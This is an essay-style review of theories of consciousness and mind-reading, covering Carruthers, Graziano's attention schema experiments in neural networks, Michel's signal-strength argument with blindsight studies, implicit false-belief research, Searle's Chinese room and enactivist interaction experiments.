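In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers defended a different claim, that we find out what we think and want by interpreting ourselves with the same mind-reading system we use on other people. Some of his evidence comes from patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. One patient got up when an experimenter flashed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere. Asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. His left hemisphere, which produced the answer, hadn't received the word, so he had apparently interpreted his own behaviour as an onlooker might, though it felt to him like simply knowing.

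One can accept this without accepting the earlier theory, which Carruthers later gave up. The 2011 claim would be hard to defend if some people read others' minds badly but knew their own thoughts as well as anyone does. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who think we use separate mechanisms to read other minds and to know our own, have argued that autism provides such cases. Many autistic people do well on tests of mind-reading, so it is doubtful that autism can settle the question.

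Sebastián objects to the theory of 2000. He imagines two women who are equally good at telling whether a partner is having an orgasm, though only one of them has ever had one. Both attribute a pleasurable feeling to the partner. But the experienced woman attributes a feeling *like hers*, and she would be wrong if her partner's felt quite different. The other woman can't attribute that feeling, so perhaps she thinks of the pleasure of the best chocolate she has ever tasted. If she later has an orgasm, she will realise that her partner wasn't feeling that kind of pleasure.

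So the part of ordinary mind-reading that attributes feelings already uses felt experience. Sebastián concludes that felt experience can't be a by-product of mind-reading. He claims only that ordinary people learn what a feeling is like from experience, not that nobody could ever know this without having had the feeling.

Carruthers could reply that mind-reading evolved in two stages. A simple form attributed beliefs, desires and perceptions, and this made perceptions conscious. A fuller form then used those conscious perceptions to attribute feelings. Sebastián answers that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and that the fuller form would have brought no benefit if the simple form already predicted behaviour well enough.

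This answer isn't very convincing. The fuller form might need little extra brain tissue, and someone who attributes the right feeling may well predict behaviour better, as the pain patients' low ratings of accidents suggest. Sebastián's argument is also limited to feelings, so it gives no reason to think the thief must be conscious to work out a belief about a torch.

### A model of attention

In Michael Graziano's theory, awareness and mind-reading have a common source. Attention is the process by which signals compete for the brain's limited resources. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) propose that the brain controls attention better if it has a simplified model of it, an attention schema, much as it uses a simplified model of the body to control the limbs. The schema represents something more like a mind taking hold of an apple, without the neurons or the competition,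 and this leads the brain to conclude that it has a subjective experience of the apple.

The brain can model other people's attention too. If the thief's brain represents the guard as aware of the torch, it can roughly predict what the guard will do next. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review, quotes an early paper in which Graziano and Sabine Kastner claimed that the same machinery computes other people's awareness and our own.

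*Illusionism Big and Small* classes this as a kind of higher-order theory, like the one Sebastián attacks, because a model of attention represents a mental process. But Graziano mainly wants to explain why people are convinced that they have felt experience. Someone who thinks experience is more than that conviction will object that he hasn't explained experience itself.

Researchers have tested the functional side of the theory in artificial agents. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a network to use a movable window of attention to track a ball through a noisy scene and catch it with a paddle. The network did far worse without an attention schema. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling visuospatial attention*, gave a similar agent spare capacity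 to use in any way that helped. The agent developed a schema, which helped most when the agent had little other information about where its window was.

These two experiments concern an agent's control of its own attention. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of connecting attention to a module that might control it, using teams of agents that had to avoid ghosts or clean a maze together. The arrangement closest to Graziano's theory did best, but the researchers call its advantage marginal and their results preliminary.

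Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined whether one network could judge another's attention. They first trained networks to sort pictures, for instance into golf balls and garbage trucks. "Attention" here meant a set of numbers that determine how much each part of the picture influences the rest of the processing. Some networks also had to learn to predict their own attention. Each network then learned to tell real records of another network's attention from scrambled ones. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, where guessing would give 50%.

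| | Judge has a schema | Judge has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Observed network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Observed network has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the judge a schema added at most ten percentage points, while giving one to the *observed* network added 18 to 26. So modeling its own attention makes a network somewhat better at reading others, but mainly makes it easier for others to read.

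Farrell and colleagues think that a network which has to predict itself learns to keep its attention simple, but the explanation may be more mundane. The networks with a schema could also switch off parts of their attention, and the researchers recorded the attention pattern after this switching. The switching made the pattern sparser, which may make scrambling easier to spot. Testing a network that could switch off parts of its attention but never had to predict its attention would help to separate the two explanations.

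In another of their experiments, two networks coloured in a picture together. They earned points for each newly coloured pixel and lost points when both chose the same one. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average of 2.04, about 16% more than the 1.76 earned by pairs without schemas. Mixed pairs earned 1.91. In these, the network without a schema came to act more boldly while its partner stayed cautious, presumably because the partner had become predictable. Schemas made no significant difference to how well the networks sorted pictures, so the gain didn't come just from making the networks more complicated.

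These networks' scores don't show whether a system can model others without being aware of anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that, if Graziano is right, an AI system with attention and a descriptive model of that attention might develop consciousness. A supporter of his theory could therefore say that the networks have a crude beginning of awareness, though a critic will say that they just classify arrays of numbers.

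Evidence from people could count against Graziano's theory. If people controlled their attention to things they weren't aware of just as well as to things they were, that control wouldn't need the schema. It would also be a problem for the theory if a brain injury destroyed someone's ability to represent what others are aware of but left their own awareness intact.

### Weak signals

An experimenter might try to avoid relying on these theories by testing whether people can perform a task when they aren't conscious of the relevant information. Usually this means flashing a picture briefly, then masking it with a pattern. If people fail the task, researchers often conclude that it requires consciousness.

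Matthias Michel, a philosopher at MIT, argued in the abstract of a talk that most of these experiments show only that mental functions falter when they depend on degraded signals (Michel, 2025). His paper on the subject, *Consciousness doesn't do that*, appeared in January 2026. Grilo (2026) posted a summary under the same title, which a language model wrote and Michel approved.

Michel uses "signal strength" to mean how well a person can discriminate a feature. Someone who needs glasses gets a stronger signal from a road sign when she wears them. Masking a picture removes awareness of it but also weakens the signal, and harder tasks need stronger signals. So people may manage an easy task with a masked picture and fail a harder one, even if consciousness plays no part in either.

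Learning from rewards is one of Michel's examples. In some experiments, people failed to learn from masked pictures, and the researchers concluded that this kind of learning requires consciousness. But monkeys with blindsight learned to move their eyes to a hidden area using cues they apparently weren't aware of. Michel thinks the results differ because masking ruins the signal, whereas blindsight removes awareness but leaves the signal fairly strong.

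Michel also distrusts our intuitions about what consciousness does. A diner who decides against a hamburger notices herself resisting it. If an unconscious process had kept the hamburger from coming to mind, she would have noticed nothing. The same must be true of mind-reading. We remember puzzling over a friend's odd remark, but would not remember the many remarks we understood without puzzling.

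He recommends experiments that match performance. Researchers adjust the stimuli until people discriminate them equally well with and without awareness, then test whether another ability still differs. The best example is a 2011 experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, which Thorat and Chopra (2026) review in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*. G.Y., the blindsight patient whose amygdala responded to unseen faces, had to judge the positions of two striped patterns. The researchers made the patterns much fainter on his good side, and he was right 76% of the time there and 79% on his blind side. Yet in separate trials he reported seeing the patterns 43% of the time on the good side and only 3% on the blind side.

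After each answer, G.Y. could bet on being right or take a coin toss. He bet about equally often for both sides of his visual field, but his bets matched his accuracy better on the good side (a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.30). Awareness therefore went with a better sense of when he was right, and a difference in signal strength doesn't easily explain this.

Michel also favors designs in which a stronger signal makes an unconscious response worse. In one, G.Y. had to name the place where a pattern hadn't appeared. On his blind side he tended to name the place where it had, and more often as the contrast increased. This suggests that overriding a ready response takes awareness. Thorat and Chopra don't consider this clean evidence, because G.Y. was much better at locating the patterns on his good side (95%, compared with 64%).

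They put more weight on a 2006 experiment in which people picked out digits from a stream of letters while irrelevant dots moved in the background. The dots were most disruptive when 5% of them moved together, too few for people to tell the direction. At 20%, people could tell the direction, and the disruption had disappeared. Apparently people can suppress a distraction better once they are aware of it, which fits Graziano's view that awareness is involved in controlling attention.

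Eric Schwitzgebel objects that signal strength may be *part* of consciousness. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), he argues that someone who wants to know whether height helps in basketball would be silly to compare only people with equally long bones, even though such people can differ slightly in height. Michel replied in the comments that closing one's eyes also removes visual consciousness, and nobody would infer from this that every visual ability requires consciousness. That is a good defence of his complaint about masking, but it doesn't settle how closely researchers should match performance, which Michel left for another time.

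The matched experiment also depends on what blindsight is. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that blindsight patients have conscious vision, but of such poor quality that they tend not to report it. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that this could explain some of the studies, but think it is hard to explain several key findings together this way. The matching works as long as awareness is lower on one side than the other.

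### A matched test of mind-reading

None of the three main experiments in Thorat and Chopra's review concerns other minds, though they don't claim to have found every relevant study. Michel's method would be fairly easy to apply to mind-reading.

Suppose a patient like G.Y. watches a film on his good side. In it, a woman sees a ball go into the left-hand box, and the ball then moves to the right-hand box. The only clue to whether she saw the move is a picture of her head, turned towards the boxes or away from them. The picture appears on his good side in some trials and on his blind side in others. The experimenters adjust the contrast until he can say which way she was facing with the same accuracy on both sides, perhaps 77%. Then he predicts where she will look for the ball.

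If he makes full use of what he can discriminate, he should be right about 77% of the time whichever side her head appears on. If his accuracy stays at 77% on his good side but drops towards 50% on his blind side, a weak signal can't explain the difference, and awareness of the clue probably matters.

When the woman has not seen the ball move, G.Y. has to set aside his own knowledge of where it is. He had trouble overriding a ready response on his blind side, so if he fails, the reason might be poor control rather than poor mind-reading. To check this, the experimenters could replace the woman with a camera and ask him what its last photograph shows. He would still have to set aside the ball's real position, but he would not have to attribute a belief to anyone.

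Even a perfect score would show only that one *input* to mind-reading can be unconscious, since the patient would still be conscious of the boxes and of his own prediction. Existing results show less than that. In 2013 Nicolas Burra and colleagues studied T.N., a man who is blind across his whole field of view because of damage to both sides of his visual cortex. His amygdala responded more to faces looking straight at him than to faces looking away, but he didn't have to use this information to predict anything.

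### Looking in the right place

Mind-reading might also be unconscious in the second way, where people see everything that happens but don't notice that they have attributed a belief. In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told children a story about a mouse who doesn't know that his cheese has moved. As the mouse was about to return, 90% of children aged about three to four and a half looked towards where he thought the cheese was. Only 45% named that place when asked where he would go.

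In 2001 Ted Ruffman and colleagues let children bet counters on where a character would go. Children who looked at the right place still bet confidently on the wrong one, which suggests that children who look at one place and name the other aren't just unsure and hedging. G.Y.'s bets on his blind side were similar in one respect, since he too had information he couldn't fully use to judge his own answers.

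Younger infants can't answer questions or place bets, but researchers can measure how long they look at an event. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman reached for a toy in its real location, although she had no way of knowing it was there. The result may show that they expected her to act on a false belief, but it can't show that the expectation was unconscious, because infants can't report their conscious states.

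Studies of adults often describe mind-reading as "automatic", which isn't the same as unconscious. A process is automatic if it happens without our intending it and is hard to stop. Someone who overhears her own name at a party can't help recognising it, and she is conscious of it. The interference from an avatar's view in the dot task may not involve mind-reading at all. If it does, it may be automatic, but this doesn't show that people are unaware of what the avatar sees.

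Dana Schneider and colleagues reported in 2012 that adults watching films looked longer at an empty box when an actor wrongly believed it held a ball. When questioned afterwards, they didn't report having tracked his beliefs. But the effect disappeared when they had to do a demanding second task at the same time. If both results are right, the unreported tracking took effort, so it wasn't fully automatic.

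These results are shaky, however. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to repeat four influential experiments that had used people's eye movements to study false beliefs. Only one replicated reliably, and it stopped replicating when they removed some confounds. In another well-known experiment, Ágnes Kovács and colleagues found in 2010 that adults spotted a ball faster if a cartoon character expected it to be there. Jonathan Phillips and colleagues later traced the effect to the timing of a button press meant to check whether people were paying attention.

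There is somewhat better evidence that people represent another's *gaze* in ways they don't know about. In 2019 Arvid Guterstam, Graziano and colleagues asked people to judge how far a paper tube could tilt before it fell over. When a face at the side was looking at the tube, people's answers shifted slightly, as though a beam from the eyes were pushing on it. The effect vanished when the face wore a blindfold. Hardly any participants believed that eyes send out beams, so people may unconsciously use a model of seeing that they would reject if someone described it to them.

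These adults were awake and watching a screen, so such experiments can show at most that they didn't notice making a particular attribution. Someone who thinks mind-reading requires a conscious mind can still accept that not every step has to be conscious.

### The man in the room

No result of this kind would refute John Searle's objection to mechanical understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the characters, to produce sensible answers in Chinese, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Since he has done everything a computer running the same program would do, he concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

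Searle was writing about programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying, and the program has to say whether he ate it. A reader has to realise that the man was angry and why, so the question is a small test of mind-reading. In the Chinese room, Searle could give the correct answer without knowing that the story was about a man.

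Most functionalists reply that Searle is only the processor in a larger system, and we shouldn't expect a processor to understand anything. They say the whole system, including its rules and its records of the story, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. But this assumes that if he doesn't understand, nothing inside him does. Functionalists can say that the memorised program amounts to a second mind that shares his brain. That sounds odd, but the idea of memorising such a rulebook is odd too.

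Another reply is that the program should control a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols connect to real hamburgers. Searle said that the cameras' output would reach him as more symbols, and that he would still be following rules without knowing what the symbols were about.

The man in the room is conscious but doesn't understand the story, so Searle can't think that adding consciousness to a program is enough for understanding. For Searle, the conscious states have to be *about* the story. He later argued that a state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. This allows the thief to attribute a belief without noticing, so long as he could become aware of having done so, but it rules out attributions by a system that is never conscious of anything.

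No test score would count against Searle, because he grants that the room's answers are perfect. He allowed that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could understand. But he never specified those powers in enough detail for anyone to check whether a machine has them, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. His argument is best read as a claim about what we should *call* understanding, backed by an intuition about the room that many functionalists don't share.

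### Understanding between people

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher thinks that most participants in this debate start by wrongly treating people as spectators who infer hidden states. He accepts that we sometimes theorise about others or simulate them, but thinks we rarely need to. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, each responds directly to the other's pace, grip and grunts. Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo went further in 2007 and argued that people can make sense of things together in ways they could not alone. These are enactivist views, on which a living being understands the world by acting in it rather than by building an inner model of it.

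Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart published an experiment in 2009 in which two blindfolded people in different places each moved a cursor along the same line. They felt a touch on the finger whenever their cursor met a fixed object, the other person's cursor, or a lure that copied the other person's movements at a fixed distance but had no sense of touch. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person.

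About two thirds of the clicks were correct, and fewer than a quarter were on the lure. Yet on any single encounter, people were no more likely to click for the person than for the lure. They clicked more on each other because they met more often. When two people touched, both felt it and turned back, so they kept running into each other. A person who turned back to the lure found it gone, because its owner had felt nothing and moved on. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the interaction, though we would expect it to come from each person's ability to tell the other from the lure.

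This supports Gallagher and De Jaegher to some extent, but it doesn't show that social understanding has to be conscious. Di Paolo and colleagues had already found that very simple simulated agents could find each other in much the same way. Enactivists don't conclude that the agents understood one another, since they think only beings with something at stake, such as staying alive, can make sense of anything. They need a separate argument for that requirement, because the experiment would have gone the same way if the participants had nothing at stake.

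Their view also applies poorly to the thief when he watches the guard through a window. The guard doesn't know the thief is there, so they aren't interacting, but the thief can still work out what the guard believes. Gallagher can treat this as one of the rarer cases. De Jaegher can say that the thief learned to do it through years of dealing with people. That is probably true, but it makes interaction a *cause* of his understanding rather than part of it.

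Researchers could test the stronger claim, that interaction is part of understanding, by giving an onlooker exactly the information a participant has. In 1985 Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen had mothers and their babies, about two months old, interact over live video. When the babies instead saw a recording of their mother from a few minutes earlier, in which she was just as warm, they became upset or turned away. Later attempts to replicate the finding had mixed results. The babies evidently noticed that their mothers had stopped responding to them, but a spectator could notice that too. If adult onlookers with the same information understood as much about a conversation as the people in it, De Jaegher would have to give up the stronger claim. If they consistently understood less, defenders of information processing would have to explain what the onlookers were missing.
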